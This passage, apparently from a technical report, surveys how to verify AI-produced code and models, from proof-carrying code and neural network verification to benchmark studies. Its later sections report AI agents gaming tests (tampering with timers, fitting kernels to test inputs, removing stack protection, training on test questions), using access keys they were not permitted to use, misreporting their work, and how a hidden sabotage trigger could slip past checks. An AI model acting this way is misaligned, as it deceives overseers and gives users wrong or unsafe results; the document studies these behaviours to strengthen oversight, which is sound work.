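The proof takes a few lines. One rule of the policy makes both halves of a pair readable and gives them the type integer, and another makes the sum of two integers an integer. If the second load read from `16(r0)` instead, the formula would require $r_0+16$ to be readable, which the producer could not prove because no rule provides it.

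The proof is about the file itself, so the recipient needs neither a signature nor any knowledge of who made it. Altering the binary in transit will normally make the proof check fail. If the check still passes, the altered binary also obeys the policy. Checking is also fast. In early experiments with packet filters, which are small programs that decide which network packets to pass on, loading a filter and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once per filter.

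The recipient still has to trust the checker, the procedure that computes the formula, the rules of the policy, and the processor description they are based on. All of these exist before the artifact arrives, and the producer writes none of them. But the guarantee covers only what the policy requires. If the third instruction added r1 to itself, the function would return twice the first number and still pass.

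### A compiler with a proof

Reviewers who have read or verified a program's source need some assurance that the binary behaves the same way. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that whenever it turns a C program with a well-defined meaning into assembly code, the assembly code does only what the source allows. Its developers wrote the proof in Rocq, a *proof assistant*, meaning a program in which people write proofs and a small core checks each step. A company that compiled the agent's source with CompCert could apply its review of the source to the result, without worrying that the compiler had inserted code of its own. However, CompCert itself has to be compiled, and the proof doesn't cover the compiler used for that.

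Yang, Chen and colleagues tested how useful such a proof is in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the outputs of the resulting binaries. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including many in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

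CompCert had bugs too, but they were in parts the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Others came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which let the compiler emit offsets too large for the instruction to hold. After Leroy's team fixed these, about six CPU-years of testing found no more cases of wrong code. This is unusually good evidence for a proof, because the testers were trying to find bugs.

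### Checking one compilation

*Translation validation* checks the output of a single compiler run instead of proving the compiler correct. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers had already proved that its C source meets a full specification. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended that proof to a binary compiled with unmodified GCC.

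The method first converted the machine code into mathematical functions, using a tool that also produces a proof of each conversion. It then put the C source and the converted binary into a common form and used automatic solvers to show, function by function, that equal inputs lead to equal results. Loops needed an extra argument to match each pass in the source with the corresponding pass in the binary. The method covered 9,500 lines of C at GCC's first optimisation level and most of the kernel at the second. It left out hand-written assembly and the instructions that control hardware directly.

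In the server example, translation validation would let the company accept the agent's own binary if it also had the source, but compiling the library itself would usually be much less work. Validation is most useful to someone who needs an ordinary optimising compiler but cannot risk trusting it.

### Formats that the recipient checks on loading

Two widely used formats restrict programs so tightly that the recipient can establish safety without an attached proof. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that web browsers and some servers run. Before running a module, the browser goes through the code once and tracks the type of every value. It rejects the module if an instruction would receive the wrong type or a jump would lead anywhere except a marked block. The browser confines memory accesses to the module's own memory as the module runs, rather than proving beforehand that they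 are in bounds, and stops the module if an address falls outside. The module can call only the outside functions its host supplies.

The company could ask the agent for a WebAssembly module and run it without access to files or the network. The library could not then open a connection or read other programs' memory, whatever the agent had put in it. It could still return wrong answers, put one customer's data in another customer's reply, or run forever unless the company set a time limit. Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel found in *Everything Old is New Again* (2020) that a faulty module can overwrite its own data in ways that the protections of an ordinary binary would prevent.

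eBPF is a format for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, for instance to filter packets. Before accepting a program, the kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through it and records whether each register holds a number or an address, and within what range. It allows a load from a packet only if the program has already compared the address with the end of the packet. It also has to establish that the program finishes. If the analysis passes a million instructions, the verifier gives up and rejects the program, so some harmless programs fail.

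The eBPF verifier is far larger than Necula's checker, and its size has contributed to errors. In 2020 and 2021, security researchers found mistakes in how it calculated the ranges of numbers, which let approved programs read and write memory they should not have reached. Even a perfect verifier would accept a firewall filter that lets every packet through, because that filter is memory-safe and finishes.

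### Pushing bounds through a network

Proofs about neural networks usually take the form "for every input in this range, the output stays in that range". A tiny learned controller shows how they work. It has one reading $x$ and two neurons of the kind called *ReLU*, which replace negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,1-x), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

Suppose the reading always lies between 0 and 2 and the command $y$ must never exceed 4. The simplest method carries an interval through each step. Since $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 3, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3. Since $1-x$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

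$$y \le 3 + 2\cdot 1 = 5,$$

which is too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the largest $h_1$, at $x=2$, with the largest $h_2$, at $x=0$.

Better methods keep the dependence on $x$. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the graph of $\max(0,z)$ lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

$$\max(0,z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

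For the two neurons, this gives $h_1 \le \tfrac32 x$ and $h_2 \le 1-\tfrac12 x$. Substituting these into the output gives

$$y \le \tfrac32 x + 2 - x = 2 + \tfrac12 x \le 3.$$

That proves the property for every reading between 0 and 2, including the infinitely many that no test would try.

In larger networks, the lines are often too loose as well, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. Here it could split at $x=1$, where the second neuron switches off. For $x\le1$, both neurons are at most 1, so $y\le3$. For $x\ge1$, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 3, so $y\le3$. Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could require $2^{300}$ cases. Verifiers avoid most of these by first using bounds to find as many neurons as possible that are always on or always off.

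### From ACAS Xu to the current competition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the study that established the field, examined ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers wanted to replace about two gigabytes of lookup tables with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

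The Reluplex solver proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, taking about 11 minutes per network on average. It also proved that one network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, which took about 50 hours. The solver found a counterexample to one other property and ran out of time on another.

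Verifying the same networks is now routine. MathWorks provides a packaged example for users of its software, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The networks also appear in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists each network as having about 13,000 weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems with a total time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes each.

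The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. In each of its 18 problems, a verifier must determine whether altering an image's pixels can change the classification, with the number of altered pixels ranging from one to all of them across the problems. Tran, Bak and colleagues had already verified VGG16 for narrow families of altered images in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). Such a proof covers only the chosen image and alterations, so it doesn't show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general.

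The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the range of inputs and the network's architecture matter as much. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. The image transformers in the ViT benchmark, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights. The sentence classifier has about 4,000 weights and takes each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The agent's small language model has a billion weights and takes free text as input, which puts it far outside the range of these networks.

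The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with splitting. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak created in two months with Claude Code, came second among the 13 tools. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. But a tool that answers "the property holds" doesn't have to supply a proof that a small checker could verify. If another tool gives the opposite answer, the organisers ask that tool for an input that breaks the property. Without such a proof, the company would have to trust the whole verifier, which in vibecheck's case includes a large body of code that a language model wrote.

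Rounding can also prevent a proof from holding for the deployed network. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of operations can affect the result. According to Ladner and colleagues, an output very close to the limit may satisfy a property in one implementation and violate it in another. A company can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs.

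### Proofs that language models write

The main practical objection to proofs about software has long been the amount of work they take. The original proof for seL4 took roughly 20 person-years. Language models are now reducing that work, and a wrong proof from a model does little harm because the checker rejects it.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often models could write a program and prove that it met a given formal specification. On one set of tasks, the best model succeeded 76% of the time in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, and 31% in Verus, which verifies programs in Rust. On 4,006 tasks in Lean, a proof assistant, the best model succeeded 38% of the time. In DafnyBench, an easier test, models restore missing proof hints to a finished program. The best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal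 Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). These figures come from 2025 models, so they probably understate current models' abilities.

GPU kernels are a promising case because the specification often exists already, as a slow but readable program in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. The task is to prove that the fast kernel computes the same function. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a checker that can do this for matrix multiplication, convolutions and several forms of attention, whether a person, a compiler or a language model optimised the kernel. *ProofWright* (2025) used agents to write the annotations that an existing verifier needs to prove memory safety and the absence of data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location while another is using it, so the result can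 depend on timing. Simply prompting a model to use the verifier had failed badly.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) gave models 30 PyTorch programs and five valid attempts at each. The model had to write a CUDA kernel, prove in Lean that the kernel matched the original program, and separately prove it safe. Claude Opus 5 completed both proofs for 22 of the 30 programs, and GPT-5.6 Terra for 11. Opus proved equivalence for all 30, but each model proved safety for only 23. Each model had a single run, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate.

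The proofs exposed errors that ordinary tests would probably miss. One of Opus's kernels returned negative zero where the original returned positive zero, and Opus corrected it after the proof failed. GPT-5.6 Terra's kernel for softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, ignored entries marked "not a number" when looking for the largest score, whereas the original passed them on. Terra made the same mistake in all five attempts.

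Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, worked closer to the hardware, including on kernels in PTX. Their system describes the GPU and each of its operations in Lean before it receives any kernel. Agents then write a proof for each kernel, and anyone can recheck the certificate in Lean without the agents. This is close to Necula's scheme, with a language model as the producer.

GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX, and Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations. The other three models that attempted the single-operation PTX kernels proved 25% to 58% of them. Opus averaged about 107 million input tokens per kernel, so these proofs are still expensive, but a company could spread the cost over every run of a heavily used kernel.

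Zhang and colleagues then made small damaging changes to verified kernels, and the system rejected all 42 altered versions. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software. The tenth contained a previously unreported data race, but the value involved was never used and the output was correct. The ten kernels needed some rewriting before verification, so the theorems apply to the rewritten versions. In nine of the ten, the rewriting slightly changed the kernel's meaning, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

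### What the specification leaves out

A proof establishes only its stated claim, which may omit important properties. Zhang and colleagues, for example, model the GPU as having unlimited memory, so a kernel could write outside its assigned area and still be certified. They also assume exact arithmetic, so the proof gives no limit on rounding error. Browne and colleagues account for rounding, but they assume that functions such as the exponential are computed identically in the kernel and the original. They warn that a certificate could create unearned confidence in code used outside the certificate's stated conditions.

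Such gaps matter more when the agent is under suspicion. An honest agent's mistakes could fall anywhere, so a proof that covers most of a kernel's behaviour will catch most of them, but a dishonest agent could confine its misbehaviour to whatever the proof leaves out. It might also weaken the statement being proved. In the system of Browne and colleagues, the agent chooses the conditions under which its kernel has to be safe. It is told to choose the weakest reasonable ones, but nothing enforces this. The company should therefore write, or at least read, the specification, which will usually be much shorter than the kernel.

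The usual reply is that the most important safety properties are narrow and easy to state. "Never touch memory outside these buffers" means the same for every library, so one group of experts can write the rule once and many users can scrutinise it for years. WebAssembly and eBPF depend on shared rules like this. When a kernel is a faster version of an existing one, the old version also provides most of the remaining specification. A proof that the two agree on every input would rule out even the 64-bit trigger that a year of random testing would almost certainly miss. If the company also had proofs of memory safety and a time limit, it would know nearly everything it wants to know about the kernel.

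The reply is weaker for networks. Many competition problems test only whether a small change to an image can alter its label, and a network can pass while consistently giving the wrong label. The ACAS Xu properties are more meaningful, but they cover single pieces of advice, and an aircraft needs a sequence of them to avoid a collision. For the agent's small language model, nobody can write a formula for "a correct and helpful response". The company could specify a response's length, its format or a list of forbidden words, but a runtime guard can enforce those on each response far more easily than anyone could prove them about a billion weights.

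## Experiments on what AI agents submit when only a test judges

A company that has no proof about a kernel or a model usually relies on an automatic test. It can ask an agent for many attempts, run the test on each and keep the one with the best score. The test then becomes the agent's target. This weakens the statistical argument for testing, because the $3/n$ bound assumes that nobody fitted the artifact to the test inputs, and an agent that can see or guess those inputs may do so. Several research groups have recorded what AI systems submit under these conditions, for low-level code and for trained models.

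### Assembly code that passes its tests

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave language models C programs together with the assembly code that GCC produces at -O3, its highest optimisation level, and asked for faster assembly. They collected 8,072 programs from programming competitions, averaging 130 lines of assembly, and kept 200 for evaluation. They trained a small open model on the rest by trial and error, with a reward equal to the rewrite's speedup if it passed every test and zero otherwise.

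The trained model, SuperCoder, passed every test on 95.0% of the evaluation programs, up from 61.4% before training. Its code ran 1.46 times as fast as GCC's on average. This average counts a failed or slower rewrite as a speedup of 1, because a user could keep GCC's version. When SuperCoder received only the C source, without GCC's version, it produced nothing that compiled.

A pass shows that the rewrite matched the original program on about nine inputs, the average number of tests per program. Even if those inputs had been drawn at random from real use, nine passes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 28%. The tests were better than that suggests, because they exercised on average 96.2% of the original program's lines and 87.3% of its branches. They could still miss faults in the untested branches or in special cases that a rewrite adds. Wei and colleagues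 could not prove equivalence instead, because existing checkers for assembly cannot handle the control flow in these programs.

They also compared GCC's assembly with rewrites by Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 existing models they evaluated. Some changes were plain improvements, such as replacing a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with a single processor instruction. But in about a quarter of the rewrites that passed every test, the model had removed the compiler's *stack protection*, a check that stops a program when data has overrun its place in memory. The program runs slightly faster without the check, and a test that never overruns memory cannot detect that it is missing. This hardly matters for a competition program, but the agent's library in the server example handles requests from strangers, so removing the check would make it easier to attack without changing its test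 results.

### When all zeros count as correct

Because of rounding, a correct GPU kernel rarely matches the original program exactly, so the test has to allow some error. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark in which models replace PyTorch programs with faster kernels, accepts a kernel if every number in its output satisfies

$$|y-\hat y| \le \tau + \tau\,|\hat y|.$$

Here $y$ is the original program's result, $\hat y$ is the kernel's result, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, which is 0.01 for 16-bit numbers and 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) pointed out that a kernel that returns only zeros can pass. The condition then becomes $|y| \le \tau$, which holds whenever every correct value is within the tolerance of zero.

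The benchmark's softmax problem is an example. The input has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, and softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. The average correct value is therefore

$$\frac{1}{393{,}216} \approx 2.5\times10^{-6},$$

which is about 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. The largest correct value is only $4.0\times10^{-6}$, so zeros pass at the 32-bit tolerance as well. Of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues checked, four accept all zeros at 16 bits and two at 32 bits.

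Two kernels in the researchers' own results had benefited from this. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual values averaged about 0.001 and stayed within the tolerance. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.741, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored 283. They investigated that one because the speed of the chip's memory limits softmax, so no real softmax could be that much faster. KernelBench's check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for forbidden library calls and they made none.

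The remedy is to measure the error relative to the size of the right answer:

$$\frac{\|\hat y-y\|}{\|y\|} < 0.02,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. All zeros give a ratio of exactly 1. The block-by-block kernel's values were about 384 times too large, which gives a ratio of about 383, and the nearly empty output gives about 1. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would also have caught both kernels.

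Stricter checks can also introduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues accidentally gave the original program and the kernel different random weights in an early version of their verification, which made three correct kernels appear to be wrong by 140%. After fixing this and other mistakes, they confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 problems for GPT-5.6, with a median speedup of 1.235x.

A kernel that returns all zeros can also be correct. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports three KernelBench problems in which the steps cancel out, so the result is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three and scored speedups of up to 235x. The researchers dropped these problems because the kernels were correct and the specification was at fault.

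### Hidden inputs and a fairer baseline

KernelBench draws its test inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and gives the model the code that generates them. A model can therefore pass with a kernel that works only for small positive numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on the benchmark with three hidden variants of each input, made by multiplying its numbers by 3, 0.01 and −1. They kept the input dimensions fixed because writing a kernel for particular dimensions is a normal way to make it faster.

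The negative inputs exposed the most failures. GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, returned the input unchanged when it had the test's exact dimensions. That is correct for positive numbers, and the kernel scored a speedup of 374. It computed ReLU correctly for inputs of any other size, so varying only the dimensions would not have revealed the fault. Zhang and colleagues regard this as deliberate reward hacking, and the match with the test's dimensions is hard to explain otherwise.

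Other failures look like ordinary mistakes. Another of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough on the original inputs but gave errors of up to 0.24 on larger ones. On 14% of the problems, at least one model passed the standard test and failed a hidden one, but this figure includes both cheating and mistakes like this.

The hidden inputs don't solve the tolerance problem. Multiplying the softmax inputs by 3 raises the largest correct value only to about $8\times10^{-6}$, far below the error of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues allowed. By the arithmetic above, a softmax kernel that returned only zeros would still pass every variant.

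They also changed the PyTorch baseline that the kernels were compared against. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply matrices much faster at slightly reduced precision, and PyTorch users can turn this feature on with one line of code. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with the feature off, so a kernel could appear to be an improvement just by using it.

With the hidden inputs and the fairer baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The other six models did worse. Most of the fall came from the baseline. On problems that chain several operations, the new baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline lowered it to 0.90. Kernels fitted to their test inputs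 can give a company's customers wrong answers, whereas a flawed baseline wastes the company's time and money.

In a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the chained operations, so the 0.88 doesn't hold for AI-written kernels in general.

### Tampering with the measurement

Some agents interfere with the test instead of fitting their work to it. For *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 235 kernel optimisation problems over several rounds. Each new group of agents could start from the valid submissions of earlier groups. The organisers rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking.

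| Kind of shortcut | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a saved answer instead of calculating it | 67 | 1.6% |
| Rarer kinds together | 29 | 0.7% |

Lower precision is the most common of these and probably the mildest. Lin and colleagues allow it when the results stay within tight limits, so many of the rejected kernels may simply have been poor approximations. Altering the timer, or hiding work from it, makes the measured speed false even if the answers are right. The company in the server example would eventually notice, because its customers would wait as long as before. Returning saved answers is more dangerous once a kernel is in use, since a later request may need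 a different answer.

To catch these shortcuts, the organisers' test program gave each kernel fresh inputs as it ran and checked that nobody had altered the timing functions. A language model also checked the source of every submission before it ran. Lin and colleagues report only the combined total, so readers can't tell how much the language model contributed, and the 589 exclude any shortcut that every method missed. A missed shortcut could also spread, because a kernel that appears faster than it is makes an attractive starting point for the next group of agents.

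The benchmark includes one check that doesn't depend on recognising a particular trick. For each problem, it estimates the shortest possible running time on the hardware:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{calculations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

A kernel that finishes in less than this minimum time goes to an audit. The same check catches the ReLU kernel described earlier. Its input had 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so a genuine kernel has to read 6.4 gigabytes and write 6.4 gigabytes. The chip that Zhang and colleagues used moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so the minimum is about 2.7 milliseconds. Even if PyTorch had taken four times the minimum, a speedup of 374 would mean the kernel finished in 0.03 milliseconds. The check catches only implausible speeds, so it would have passed the softmax kernel that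 scored 1.741 if the original program was far enough above the minimum time.

Lin and colleagues also saw submissions whose source files contained compiled machine code, which a reviewer of the source could not read. They do not report how many. A rule that agents may deliver only source code needs a check for embedded binaries, because a valid source file can contain one.

### Reading the kernels that passed

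After all their tests, Zhang and colleagues had 453 kernels that gave acceptable answers on every variant of the inputs and still beat the fairer baseline. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each kernel's source, along with the original PyTorch program, and asked each model to judge whether the kernel was a legitimate optimisation. Both models flagged the same six kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, and Claude alone another eight.

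The researchers reviewed the six by hand and confirmed four as hacks. The other two hard-coded the length of a loop to suit the problem's dimensions, as human engineers routinely do.

In one confirmed case, reading the source revealed an error that the test missed. The problem combines a large table of predictions with a list of targets and averages the result over about a billion entries. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the rows of the table instead of the columns, so it calculated the wrong quantity. Because the test filled the table and the list with random numbers, the kernel's average was almost the same as the correct one. Every variant of the test accepted the kernel, but both judges pointed to the wrong index in the source. Whether Kimi took a shortcut or made a mistake, the kernel would have given wrong results on a customer's real data.

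A kernel written by Gemini 3 Flash replaced a normalisation step with a constant. The constant is correct as long as no group in the data is empty, and the random test inputs never produced an empty group.

The remaining two cases are weaker. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2% in speed by starting a network from zeros instead of random values, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. In the other, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for running products that stops once the product reaches zero. This is correct for ordinary numbers multiplied in order, because every later product is also zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude both judged this kernel and reached the same verdict for different reasons. GPT-5.5 objected only that it would mishandle special values such as infinity. Claude misread the code and objected that the kernel would fail on inputs of 1 or more, but with those inputs the product never reaches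 zero, so the kernel keeps going.

Requiring both judges to agree also leaves real errors out of the count. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra whose effects were too small for the tests to detect. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from the original on special values, the kind of error that Browne and colleagues' proofs exposed. The four in 453 are therefore confirmed cases of exploitation, and the number of kernels that don't quite compute the right function could be ten times higher. Zhang and colleagues report no manual review of the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged, so the number of problems both judges missed is unknown. The judges had also written some of the kernels, although each flagged at least one of its own.

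The experiment supports asking an agent for source code even when the tests are good, because some errors were visible only in the source. It doesn't show how much worse a reviewer would do with a compiled file, since no judge received the same kernels in compiled form.

Keeping the test code from the agent may prevent some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues asked for new kernels for the four confirmed cases, this time describing the inputs only in general terms, and none of the hacks recurred. Four cases are a small sample, but a company can easily take the same precaution by giving the agent a specification and withholding its test data.

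### Models that agents trained

An agent that trains a model can take other shortcuts. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on a single GPU. The organisers then scored the model it delivered on the benchmark's test questions. The delivered model is similar to the small model in the server example.

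The rules barred agents from training on the test questions, altering the scoring program, or training any model except the one they were given. A language model checked each run for contaminated training data and substituted models. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the published averages still include scores from any cheating that the checker missed.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain probably came from the models learning the expected answer format, because the base models averaged 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

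Rank and colleagues report that agents sometimes trained on the test questions, submitted a downloaded model that was already post-trained, or generated training data with access keys they had found and were not permitted to use. These kinds of cheating leave evidence in different places.

Training on the test questions raises the score, so cheating looks like success. The weights are little help in detecting it, because nobody can read the training examples off them. The best evidence is the work record, which contains the commands the agent ran and the data it loaded. Without that record, a company could write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops, a check similar to the hidden inputs used for kernels.

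A company can sometimes detect a substituted model by comparing the delivered weights with the developers' own post-trained versions, which are public. An unaltered copy would match number for number. The score is weaker evidence. A model that performs as well as the developer's own after ten hours of work looks suspicious, but agents sometimes achieve this legitimately on a narrow target. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. The agent had trained the model only for that test, while Google had trained its version for general use.

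The unauthorised use of an access key may leave no sign in the weights or the score, because a model trained on data obtained with a stolen key can be identical to one trained on data that somebody paid for. Only the work record or the key owner's bill would reveal the unauthorised use.

Work records can also count in an agent's favour. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that used more than 70 function names to recognise and remove training examples resembling the test problems. The delivered model scored 37.3% on the coding benchmark, up from zero, but the company would not have learned about the filter from the model file or the score.

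Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, used records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to study how agents choose their training methods. They counted a training experiment only if a command had started to update a model's weights. By this measure, 900 runs contained training and 438 did not. A run without training doesn't necessarily mean the agent was dishonest, because it may have failed and handed back the base model. But if such a run delivers a much better model, a reviewer has good reason to ask where the model came from.

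The agents in these records were persistent but rarely changed their overall training strategy. They did so in 74 of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next (2.1%) and otherwise adjusted details. In a later experiment by Lim and colleagues, an agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, but never ran it. Someone who inspected only the agent's files could have concluded that it had trained the model that way. A reviewer therefore needs a log of the commands that ran, and the log should come from the platform because an agent that writes its own can leave things out.

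Newer models may still cheat in this way. Lim and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for their experiments over Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In preliminary runs, the newer models either gave highly variable results or contaminated their training data, for instance by training on the test. Lim and colleagues give no rate for each model and treat contamination as outside the scope of their study, so these runs suggest a risk but do not measure how common it is.

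### Shortcuts and sabotage

The shortcuts in these experiments all served to raise a score, which often made them easier to find. The softmax kernel's 283-fold speedup drew attention because it was impossible, and the ReLU kernel with a 374-fold speedup failed as soon as somebody tried negative numbers. An agent that wanted to hide a harmful fault would have reason to avoid such attention. It could deliver a kernel with an ordinary 1.2-fold speedup that gave right answers on every variant of the inputs and misbehaved only on a trigger, and neither the hidden inputs nor the minimum running time would catch it.

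The 14.5% figure in SOL-ExecBench is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would sabotage their users' work. It comes from agents under pressure to produce fast kernels, on a test they could influence. An agent that tampers with a timer will sometimes put the score ahead of the task, which is a good reason to distrust its test results, but the tampering doesn't show that the agent intends harm. A low rate of shortcuts would not be reassuring about sabotage either, because an agent with a hidden aim might avoid anything that could draw scrutiny.

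These studies cannot show what share of bad artifacts their checks missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Experimenters have to plant the faults themselves to measure that share.

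## Experiments on finding planted behaviour in compiled and obfuscated code

Grabowski and colleagues planted their backdoors for BinaryAudit, a benchmark by Quesma, a company that tests AI models. They gave AI agents the altered binaries and some clean ones, without source code or debugging symbols. The agents could use Ghidra, a second free decompiler called Radare2, and simpler tools that list a file's text strings or the external functions it calls. To pass most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

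The main programs were lighttpd, a web server; dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses and answers name lookups; Dropbear, a remote-login server; and Sozu, which spreads incoming requests across several servers. Grabowski and colleagues say the backdoors "weren't particularly sophisticated" and that a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily. The same models would probably find fewer changes made by an agent trying to hide them.

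Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection rate in the February 2026 results, at 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. The 28% false positive rate was for all the tested models together, not Opus 4.6 alone. The updated ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 49% detection and 17% false positives, and GPT-5.2-Codex at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, with 46% and 0%. At GPT-5.2-Codex's default setting, its detection rate was only 9%.

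Current models may well do better than those in the ranking, since GPT-5.4, among the newest included, was released in March 2026. But newer releases did not always improve on older ones. GPT-5.4 found 2% at its default setting and 18% at xhigh, well below GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Where the successes came from

Harbor's *binary-audit*, the benchmark's page on the testing framework it uses, lists 46 tasks, of which the ranking uses 33. Six of the 33 only test whether an agent can operate the decompilers, eight contain clean binaries, and 19 contain backdoors. Three result pages, Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* and *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, give the scores for each task. Each model attempted every task three times, which gives these totals:

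| Kind of task | Runs per model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a backdoor in dnsmasq | 24 | 21 | 19 | 14 |
| Locate a backdoor in another program | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Say which of several binaries have backdoors | 18 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| False alarms on clean binaries | 24 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Most of the successes came from dnsmasq. When the agents had to locate a backdoor in any other program, the three models together succeeded once in 45 runs. Their remaining successes came from tasks that presented several binaries and didn't ask for a location, so a lucky guess could pass. The 49% figure is therefore much better evidence of how the agents perform on dnsmasq than of how they perform on binaries in general.

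The type of backdoor may explain part of the difference. Grabowski and colleagues' dnsmasq example runs a shell command, which leaves a call that an agent can search for. The names of the Dropbear tasks suggest that those backdoors weaken the login check. A login server needs that check anyway, so an agent would have to notice that it is wrong. The three models did so in one of 27 runs.

Combining the answers of several models would not have helped on five of the 19 backdoor tasks, which all three models failed in all nine attempts. Butler and Finelli saw the same weakness in programs that vote.

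### One backdoor found and another excused

Grabowski and colleagues describe a success in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in the lighttpd web server within five minutes. It first searched the files for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions each of the server's libraries used and saw that one library could run shell commands. It traced that ability to a single function and decompiled it, which showed that the function ran any command a client put in an undocumented part of a web request. Finally, it checked that the server used the function.

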